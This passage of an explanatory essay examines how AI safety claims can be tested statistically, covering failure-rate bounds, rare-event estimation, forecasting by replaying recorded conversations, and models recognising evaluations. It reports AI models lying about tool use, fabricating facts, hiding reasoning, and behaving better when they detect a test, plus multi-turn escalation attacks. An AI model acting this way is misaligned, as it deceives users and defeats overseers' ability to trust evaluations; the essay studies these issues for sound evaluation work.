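One failure in the test with 520 prompts would have favoured the worse system by a likelihood ratio of 1.54. The clean result is weaker evidence, favouring the better system by a ratio of only 1.3. Kaur calculates that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single failure when the worse system's failure rate is above about 1 in 750.

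The calculation is right, but the conclusion is easy to misread. Suppose the worse failure rate is 1% and the better rate is 0.5%. The two systems would fail on average on about five and about three of the 520 prompts, so a single failure is fewer than expected from either and favours the better system. A clean result is stronger evidence only because it favours the better system even more. Once the worse rate passes about 1 in 375, a single failure is no longer evidence for the worse rate. Kaur says this in the body of the preprint but not in the abstract. Therefore, only when the worse rate is between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375 does a single failure count against a system while a clean result counts more strongly in its favour.

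If the test procedure has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, one reproduced failure is strong evidence that the system can produce a harmful output at all, with a likelihood ratio of about 100. A clean result is very weak evidence that it can't, because a system that can produce the output but rarely does would usually pass too.

### Harder tests instead of longer ones

A tester can also get more evidence from each trial. Suppose a red team spends a day trying to make the assistant deceive them, and would succeed against 90% of unsafe assistants but only 10% of acceptable ones. If the team fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. That result gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts do when comparing rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000.

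If another team would succeed against 90% of unsafe assistants and 85% of acceptable ones, its failure has a ratio of 0.67. Even five independent failures by that team would be slightly weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. A team that would beat 90% of both kinds would learn nothing from failing. Kaur concludes that a test's worth should be measured by the gap between the two rates, not by attack success rate, the figure red teams usually report.

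The percentages are illustrative. One caption in the preprint overstates the difference in evidence as two orders of magnitude, while the accompanying figures put it at about fivefold per attempt. Real values would be hard to obtain. A developer can estimate the first rate by trying the procedure on a model known to have the fault, but estimating the second requires a model already known to be acceptable.

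### When 520 prompts are fewer than 520 trials

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. If a red team spends a day adapting each question to the last answer, the whole day counts as one trial, however many questions the team asked. Benchmark prompts are often variations on a few templates, and a model that refuses one variation will probably refuse the others.

Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation within groups. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. As a rough guide, 520 prompts give about as much information as 150 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.57% to about 2%.

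Testers also have to decide what counts as a trial. Kaur cites Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model, in which 4 of 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt but did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. Readers therefore can't calculate the rate per response, which is the rate that matters to users.

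Independent prompts may still not represent ordinary use. Replaying recorded conversations can make a test more realistic, but with *n* clean conversations, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still about 3/*n*.

### Deaths on the road

The same arithmetic applies to live evidence. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing three by that rate gives 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

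This is the minimum, because it assumes that the cars kill nobody. If they killed people at about the same rate as human drivers, estimating that rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles. If they were 20% safer than human drivers, a trial would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer at all. A smaller difference would take even more miles to detect.

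More common outcomes are easier to study. By the same failure-free calculation, the fleet could show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries after 3.9 million miles, or about two months. But self-driving cars had already been in crashes that injured people, so this figure too is only a lower bound. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety before release by test-driving alone. Their calculation estimates how much driving is needed to support a safety claim and does not assess the cars' actual driving records.

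### Software that must almost never fail

Computer scientists had met this problem in aircraft software. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a program with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for ten billion hours before failing, so engineers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait about 114 years for the first failure.

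Engineers can also repair each bug they find and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data for a program from which testers had removed six bugs. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required standard after testers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the twenty-third alone would take about 340,000 years.

The two NASA researchers allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs infrequently in use but can run tests quickly. If a program received one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, testing it to the same standard would take 1.3 years. AI assistants partly fit this exception because a developer can run thousands of simulated conversations at once without waiting for users.

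Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, noted that cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the main doubt became whether engineers could trust the simulation and the program that judges the results. For the deception claim, the corresponding doubt is whether the graders can be trusted. Suppose they catch every deception but wrongly flag 1 honest conversation in 1,000. In 30,000 conversations with an assistant that deceives 1 user in 10,000, they would report about 3 real deceptions and 30 false ones. Someone would have to review every flag before the count could be used.

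None of this sets one numerical limit for all software. Littlewood and Strigini call the idea of such a limit absurd, because systems differ too much in complexity and in the evidence available about them. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

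### Extrapolating from near misses

An ordinary test records only whether each answer is bad. Jones and colleagues get more information by putting the same query to the model many times, since a query that draws a dangerous answer once in 200 attempts will usually look harmless to someone who tries it once. They call the share of attempts that produce the behaviour being tested for the query's elicitation probability, and find that much of the risk often comes from the few queries where this probability is highest.

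The method estimates this probability for each test query and keeps the ten highest values. It converts each value *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and plots the score against the logarithm of the share of queries that are at least as risky. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives reason to expect the points for the riskiest queries to fall roughly on a straight line. Extending this line gives a forecast for larger numbers of queries, so 1,000 test queries can yield an estimate for the riskiest query in 100,000.

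The team, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method on Anthropic's models with machine-written requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test requests, was too low 72% of the time. The team's method still had an average error, measured on a logarithmic scale, equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some of its forecasts must have been badly wrong.

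Most of these experiments measured the probability that the model would produce one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation, rather than the probability that it would give any useful instructions. In a smaller experiment, the team sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

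The method assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries, and that the ten riskiest test queries already follow the line that rarer ones will follow. Attackers can break the first assumption by changing tactics once they see how a model responds. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. They considered a millionfold extrapolation, from 1,000 test queries to a billion in use, too expensive to simulate. A developer could test the method at that scale by publishing a forecast before release and comparing it with the logs from use.

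### Making failures common, then correcting for it

Another approach, importance sampling, uses a version of the model that fails more often. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes steering a model towards unsafe answers, sampling from the altered model, and weighting each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If the altered model gives an answer 1 time in 10 and the original gives it 1 time in 100,000, each instance counts as one ten-thousandth. In the paper's experiments, this method could estimate rates of harmful answers with 5% of the samples that plain repeated sampling would need.

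This works only if the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. If the original occasionally deceives people by leaving things out, while the altered model tells crude lies, omissions will hardly ever appear in the sample and the estimate may be far too low. A single omission that does appear may be weighted so heavily that it dominates the result. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage, and warns that the estimate can collapse even when the altered model fails often.

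In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, not the altered one, and repeatedly shift effort towards half-finished answers that seem to be heading for a failure. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with plain sampling, on both small and large models. But the method needs a way to recognise such answers early, which may be easier when the failure is a recipe for chlorine gas than when it is a subtle deception.

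These methods let testers sample fewer answers to the prompts they already have, but they don't show what users will ask. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the study of rare events in these models as "still in its infancy".

### What prior knowledge can add

A developer usually knows more about its system than the test results alone. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out how much such knowledge can help. They began with an observer who has none, and sees a program run for a time *t* without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time *s* without failing is then

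*t* / (*t* + *s*).

The program has an even chance of running without failure for as long as it already has. If we count conversations instead of hours, then after the developer's 1,000 clean conversations there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will all be clean, but only about a 1 in 10,000 chance that the next ten million will be.

An observer who already has good reasons for confidence can expect a longer run without failure than the test alone would support, but that expectation then rests mostly on those reasons. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, engineers want even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but they can test it for only a thousand. To reach that conclusion after the test, they essentially have to believe it before the test starts.

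A developer might point to its record with earlier products. If its last five assistants all met the standard and the observer knows nothing else, the probability that the next one will meet it is 6/7, or about 86%. Even that figure holds only if the new assistant resembles the old ones in the ways that matter, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure such similarity in software. Adding a long clean test to a good record increases confidence, but not dramatically.

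The same difficulty arises for self-driving cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to an engineers' mailing list, describes a revised version of Kalra and Paddock's problem that gives developers credit for the precautions they took before driving began. The post calls this version more realistic, since nobody would build such a car without such precautions, but reports that strong claims are still hard to prove.

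## Can offline tests forecast behaviour after release?

Most offline tests produce a score, such as the share of harmful requests a model refused, and readers have to guess what it implies for ordinary use. A forecast commits the developer to a claim about how often a particular behaviour will occur after release, and the logs can later show that the claim was wrong.

A developer with a product already in use can base such forecasts on recorded conversations. OpenAI does this with a method it calls deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with how several models behaved after release.

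### Replaying recorded conversations

Suppose a developer is about to replace the model in its product with a new one. Deployment simulation then has five steps:

1. The developer picks user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to that message and deletes the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
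4. The developer fixes the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and runs the graders. The share of replies they flag is the forecast.
5. After release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compares the two rates.

For example, someone may have asked the old model about a drug, read the answer, and then asked whether she could drink alcohol while taking it. The new model receives the whole exchange and answers the question about alcohol.

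Because the developer picks messages at random, each kind of request appears about as often as it does in use. This is not true of a set of prompts chosen for their difficulty. The failure rate on such a set may help find weaknesses, but it is a poor guide to how often users will encounter them.

### The forecasts

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, dated August 2025 to March 2026, from four releases in the GPT-5 series. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they reply. The team took conversations to replay from the original GPT-5 and made forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. Those for GPT-5.4 were the stronger test because the team fixed them before looking at the outcomes, which covered the second and third weeks after release.

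The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine include inventing web search results and falsely claiming to have finished work. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies.

A forecast needs a comparator, just as a trial does, and the team chose two. One assumed that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model. The other used OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real user prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI already used these prompts in its published safety reports, but they covered only nine of the 20 categories. To turn scores on them into rates, the team fitted a line for each category to the scores and real-world rates of three earlier models. Three points are very few for fitting a line, so challenging prompts may be able to forecast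 better than they did in this comparison.

The table gives a selection of the GPT-5.4 results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
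| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly forecast that lying about tools would become three times as common. The forecast rate was about 1 in 500 replies for this kind of deception alone, so a developer about to advertise fewer than 1 deception in 10,000 conversations would have had good reason not to.

### How good were they?

OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the three releases. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast off by that factor would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. However, according to the published rates, the nine largest errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates, which are more dangerous than overestimates in a safety forecast.

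Williams and colleagues also tested whether the simulation could predict which misbehaviours would become more or less common. In 13 cases where challenging prompts were available, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one release and the next. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts drew no bad replies from any model and so could not rank the models. Those misses should count, because a test that every model passes is a poor forecasting tool. But extremism accounts for much of the difference between the two methods: without it, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7 of 10.

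Over all 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of forecasting accuracy than it seems, because some misbehaviours are always hundreds of times as common as others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between forecast and outcome, while using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast, without any simulation, gives 0.87.

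The team had publicly registered a stricter comparison in advance. If the graders flag *K* of *N* real replies and the forecast rate was *p*, the forecast's penalty is

−[*K* ln *p* + (*N* − *K*) ln(1 − *p*)].

The penalty is larger when the forecast gave the actual count a lower probability. The team averaged the difference in penalties between the simulation and each comparator across the categories. They then calculated how often a result at least as favourable to the simulation would arise if chance alone determined which method did better in each category. For the nine categories with challenging prompts, chance could produce 512 patterns of wins and losses. Twenty-four are at least as favourable to the simulation as the actual result, so the p-value is 24/512, or 0.047.

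That is just under the conventional significance threshold of 0.05. Compared with assuming that nothing changes, the simulation showed no overall advantage (p = 0.66). It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its loss on fabricated facts cancelled its gain on lying about tools, and calculator hacking made the total worse.

Even the narrow pass needs a qualification, because the team revised the analysis twice.

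| Stage | p-value against "nothing changes" | p-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts filed on 6 March, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts revised on 20 April, after release but before the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Same forecasts, with comparators corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The April revision came from making the simulation more realistic. The later corrections fixed two mistakes that had made the comparators look worse than they were. One mistake was entering GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7. Williams and colleagues disclose all this and say the final result should not count as confirmatory. The only forecasts the team made entirely before release did not beat either comparator under the registered test.

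The simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 with GPT-5.4, and in three of the nine that changed less. Developers most need to know about the larger changes. But the old rate is bound to be a poor forecast for categories selected because their rates changed, and nobody can know before release which categories those will be.

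### Why some forecasts failed

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator but behaves as though it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so the forecast implied an improvement, but the behaviour became about three times as common.

To find the source of such errors, the team had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. This kept the model and the conversations the same as in real use, so any large difference in rates had to come from the simulated environment. They then compared this replay with GPT-5.4's replay of the older GPT-5.2 conversations. Both replays used the same simulated environment, so the difference between them showed how much the change in conversations mattered.

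The largest errors came mainly from the environment. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main cause was that the simulated replies were generated with different software from the software ChatGPT uses, and says it has since fixed this. The figure of 2.5 comes from a diagnosis made after the event, and only a new round of forecasts can show whether the fix worked.

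Changes in the conversations were a smaller problem, but not negligible. In the typical category, misbehaviour rates varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. The team sampled conversations from a long period and now thinks using only the most recent ones might work better.

If the graders overlook some subtle kind of deception both before and after release, the forecast will match the measured outcome, but both will be too low. Some categories also depend on the model's written reasoning. For example, the graders count a fabricated fact only when the reasoning indicates that the information is untrue. If later models reveal less in their written reasoning, the graders could miss such cases both before and after release.

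The method largely misses behaviours that are too rare to appear in the sample. OpenAI puts the detection limit in its experiments at about 1 case in 200,000 messages and says the method complements red-teaming but does not replace it.

There is also some evidence on kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking. Calculator hacking was new with GPT-5.1, and the automated audit, run retrospectively, found it in the simulated conversations. This is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. The design could rule out new kinds of misbehaviour more common than about 1 in 35,000 if the audit never misses a kind that occurs at least ten times in the sample, which the team assumed but did not measure.

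### Agents and simulated tools

Replay is harder for an agent because its next step depends on the state of files, websites and other programs, and the files may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to predict.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tools. They tried this on about 120,000 recorded tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulator had access to the original recording, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only connections to online services. If the new agent issued the same command as the old one, the simulator could return the same response. If the new agent ran a program that needed no outside connection, the simulator could run it on the copied code and return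 the real output.

To check realism, the team showed a grader model one real and one simulated continuation of the same task and asked which was real. Without the extra resources, the grader chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. With all of them, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. But both the grader and the imitating model were based on GPT-5.4, so they may have shared blind spots. Better evidence comes from GPT-5.4's replays of its own coding tasks, where its misbehaviour rates were close to the real ones. The paper also gives forecasts for the next model, GPT-5.5, but does not compare them with its actual behaviour.

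Other testers have made agent tests more realistic without replaying a random sample of use. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test environment that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* describes test scenarios that Anthropic based on records of its own internal use. Scenarios like these can show how an agent behaves in a plausible situation. To forecast how often a behaviour will occur, the testers would also need to know how often each situation arises.

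### Could the model tell it was a replay?

Models can easily recognise many tests, and may behave differently when they do. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in three ways, comparing GPT-5.2's real conversations with replays and with conventional tests.

They first had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each transcript and judge whether it came from real use or a test. It classified 98.9–100% of transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and, according to OpenAI, 5.1% of replays. The clues were often crude, such as exam-style wording or a request for a file called "solution.py". Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved schoolwork or people trying out the model.

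The second measure was how often the model wrote in its reasoning that someone was testing its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. This happened in 1.2% to 26.8% of transcripts from two groups of alignment tests, and in 0.018% of real conversations.

The third measure was metagaming, meaning any reasoning about oversight, such as what a grader might want. It appeared in 62% to 76% of transcripts from the alignment tests, compared with 0.12% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rate for replays was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real use.

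In these comparisons, GPT-5.2 continued conversations that GPT-5.2 had begun. In a real forecast, a new model has to continue an older model's conversations, and the change of style might hint that it is being tested. The GPT-5.4 forecasts are somewhat reassuring, because GPT-5.4 explicitly mentioned being in a test about 2.7 times per 100,000 replies when continuing GPT-5.2's conversations, compared with 2.2 times in real use. These rates count only the times the model wrote such thoughts down.

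### Can outsiders check the forecasts?

All the authors worked at OpenAI when they tested the method, and they used OpenAI's models and graders. The registered plan and the rates for each category are public, so readers can check much of the arithmetic, but not the conversations themselves. No independent replication appears to have been published, and OpenAI acknowledges in a post accompanying the study that outside evaluators generally cannot get the data they would need.

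As a partial remedy, Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Contributors got free access to older ChatGPT models in return for letting researchers publish their chats. The team had each of the three newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations.

Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but would often mislead someone choosing between two products. Outsiders also cannot usually read a model's full reasoning. When the graders could not see it, the average error in the categories that normally rely on it rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the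 difference could have been due to chance.

An independent group could use WildChat to compare models from several companies. But its conversations came from ChatGPT users, so it may predict the behaviour of OpenAI's models better than that of other companies' models. Testing this would require another developer to publish its models' misbehaviour rates in deployment.

### What simpler tests predict

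Fixed tests have some value as forecasts. OpenAI's later post *How we measure alignment* describes a study of whether models respect warnings. Models that often engaged in metagaming respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases, so the test overstated how often they would ignore warnings. Yet models with better test scores tended to behave better in use. A developer could therefore have used this test to choose between models, but not to state how often either would ignore a warning.

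Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (13 November 2026) gives recommendations based on the company's own experience. It defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. Several of its warnings concern tests that a model can pass without doing what the testers wanted. For example, a model that refuses every question about suicide gets an excellent refusal score but fails people who need support. Anthropic recommends counting unnecessary refusals as well as harmful answers.

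Anthropic also warns against relying on single prompts. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company as explaining that people obtain harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may go wrong by the fifth. In an example from the paper, reported by Business Standard, a user planning a romance scam claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question might look harmless, even though the whole conversation reveals the plan. Anthropic's remedy is to have another AI model play the user and respond to whatever the tested model says. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

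The two companies were measuring different things, so this finding need not contradict the OpenAI study, whose preliminary experiments found no meaningful benefit from simulating more than one reply. Many of the replayed conversations already contained several messages, so the new model was often answering a fifth or sixth question. Few ordinary users try to wear down a model's safeguards, so a weakness to persistent users may barely affect the average rate, though it matters a great deal when estimating what a determined scammer could achieve.

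The results also use different units, since OpenAI counts bad replies and Anthropic's rule counts conversations with at least one. If 1 reply in 1,000 is bad and bad replies occur independently, about 1% of ten-reply conversations will contain one. A company could advertise either rate, and in this example a buyer who confused them would be off by a factor of about ten.

A test's set-up can also differ from the product's. In an account of how it protects users at risk of suicide, Anthropic says it runs the relevant tests without Claude's system prompt to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies. Forecasting how the finished product will behave would require tests with the prompt.

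Outside researchers are cautious for similar reasons. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit, says it is very difficult to make sure that evaluators can infer much from their results about settings they did not test. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) gives an example from biology. A model's success at finding errors planted in published laboratory protocols does not show that it can help someone work out why an experiment failed.

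### What a forecast adds to a score

GPT-5.4's results show that a model's score on challenging prompts may reveal little about how often it gives unsafe replies in real use. On the challenging prompts for sexual content, 6.7% of GPT-5.4's replies were unsafe, about 60 times the 0.11% rate in real use. On those for non-violent wrongdoing, its unsafe score was 0.0%, and the line fitted to earlier models therefore predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The graders found 11.4, close to the simulation's forecast of 12.0.

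A score of 0.0% correctly described what happened on those prompts, but the forecast of 0.7 was wrong, as anyone with the logs could find out. Forecasts are useful even when they fail because they can be checked in this way. A developer that publishes them before each release, with the graders, period and type of traffic fixed in advance, builds up a record of its errors. Buyers can use that record to judge how much to trust the next forecast.

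If a buyer can tolerate 10 cases of some misbehaviour per 100,000 replies and the developer forecasts 2, the actual rate will exceed the buyer's limit only if the forecast is too low by a factor of more than five. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, only the one for calculator hacking was off by that much. One such miss in 20 may be acceptable for a nuisance but not for a behaviour that could injure someone. The buyer should also ask whether the forecasts were more accurate than assuming last year's rates would continue, because a developer could build a good record by predicting no change during a period when little changed.

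### What no replay can cover

A replay contains only requests that people made to an earlier system. If the new model can send emails and the old one could not, hardly any of the recorded users will have asked for an email to be sent, so the replay will not show how often the new model sends one to the wrong person. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. People may also give a more capable model harder work, or check its answers less carefully. Red-teamers can try some of these uses before release, but they have no data on how common each will be.

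New users create a similar gap. The study included only people who let OpenAI use their chats to improve its models, and it left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from other companies' software. A hospital that builds its own assistant on GPT-5.4 would have its own system prompt and patients, and none of the 1.3 million conversations came from a deployment like that.

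The hospital could make its own forecast if it already had an assistant and kept the logs. For a first assistant, it might replay questions that patients had asked its telephone nurses. These would be closer to its needs than ChatGPT traffic. But patients may ask a machine different questions, and any recorded follow-up questions respond to the nurse's answers rather than the assistant's.

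## What if the system can tell that it is being tested?

A developer that forecasts behaviour from test conversations assumes that its model treats testers as it would treat customers. If the model acts differently because it recognises a test, the result describes how it behaves under observation. Observation is then what Cartwright and Hardie call a support factor for good behaviour, and it may be missing after release. Running more test conversations does not help if the model recognises those too.

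### Detecting, saying and acting

The term "evaluation awareness" can refer to a model detecting a test, saying so in its written reasoning, or acting on what it detected. Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, stress the need to keep these apart. A model that writes "This appears to be a test" and then behaves as it would have anyway does not distort the result. The worst case for a tester is a model that detects the test, says nothing and changes its behaviour, because its transcript looks just like that of a well-behaved model.

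Counting how often models say they are being tested probably misses some cases in which they detect it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared what six models with public weights said with the results of a probe, a simple formula that uses a model's internal activity to score how test-like a prompt appears to it. Given a random test prompt and a random prompt from a real user, the best probe for each model would pick out the test prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers to questions from an honesty benchmark contained no sign that the model was aware of being tested. The probe's scores and the models' statements hardly agreed on individual prompts.

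This does not prove that the models recognized the tests without saying so. Benchmark questions differ from chat messages in style and subject, and a probe may detect those differences even if the model draws no conclusion from them. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that a model is unaware of a test just because its reasoning doesn't mention one. It reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

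### How well models detect tests

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. The best model scored 0.83 and a human baseline 0.92, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Using a different method, Williams and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recognized conventional tests almost perfectly, which suggests that models have since improved.

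In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues listed models' growing ability to tell tests from deployment among the year's main developments, and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research found the ability in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. In November the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported more signs of the ability in that model than in GPT-6 Astra.

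A model can start to reason about being tested without anyone deliberately training it to. OpenAI found that reasoning about grading and oversight increased while it was training o3 and newer models to be more capable, and that the increase appeared in games as well as in tests. Feng and colleagues found a similar increase in OLMo 3, an open model with published training stages. The model mentioned tests about as often after the second stage of fine-tuning as after the first, but substantially more often after the last stage, which rewarded answers a computer could check.

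Anthropic has published figures for how often a model's awareness of being tested affects what it does. Investigators examine the model's internal activity during an audit, and a judge decides whether recognising the test shaped a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. This is a serious omission, because readers can't tell whether to adjust the audit's findings up or down, or by how much.

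At least one outside evaluator has decided that it could not adjust the test results. Heidari and colleagues note that the evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

### Does recognition change behaviour?

Researchers can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by suppressing that recognition. In a method called steering, they identify the pattern of internal activity that separates test prompts from others and subtract it while the model runs. When Anthropic did this to Claude Opus 4.6, the model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and with harmful system prompts, while other results changed little. thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes two explanations from the company's system card. One is that the model may be less safe in real use than its test results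 indicate. The other is that checking whether a prompt is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. In that case, it would make the same check with real users, and steering would have disabled a working safeguard.

*Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports the same pattern, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even when its recognition of tests was suppressed, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering, so recognition alone can hardly explain its better record. An earlier experiment did find an effect on deception. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, says in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert behaviour increased when his team removed passages about being tested from a model's reasoning.

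Feng and colleagues point out that in steering experiments, the pattern that marks a test may overlap with the pattern that produces refusals, so subtracting the first could reduce refusals even if recognizing the test had no influence on them. They instead selected individual neurons, the 5,000 whose activity differed most between sentences about being in a test and the rest of the reasoning. Without intervention, 12.6–51.8% of answers mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. Holding these neurons at their ordinary values cut that share to at most 1.4%.

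In QwQ-32B, the model the team studied most closely, refusals fell too, but the loss of written remarks about tests explained only 4–10% of that fall. When the team preserved the part of the neurons' output that pushes the model towards refusing, about half of the lost refusals came back, although the model still hardly mentioned tests. Much of the apparent effect of awareness in this model therefore came from the same neurons influencing both remarks about tests and refusals. It is unknown whether the same is true of Claude.

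Other researchers leave the model alone and change what it is told. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of attempts without the line and 7% with it. Fable 5.1 barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work "very tentative", and the comparison comes from a single environment.

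Ray, Srivastava and colleagues gave ten other models everyday dilemmas, along with a rule to set aside a value such as sympathy. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports that the models obeyed the rule more often when told they might be monitored than when told they would not be. Averaged over 32 values, the gap ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points. The researchers worded the rule differently for each value, so they could not fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording. Being told about monitoring also differs from working out that a realistic task is a test.

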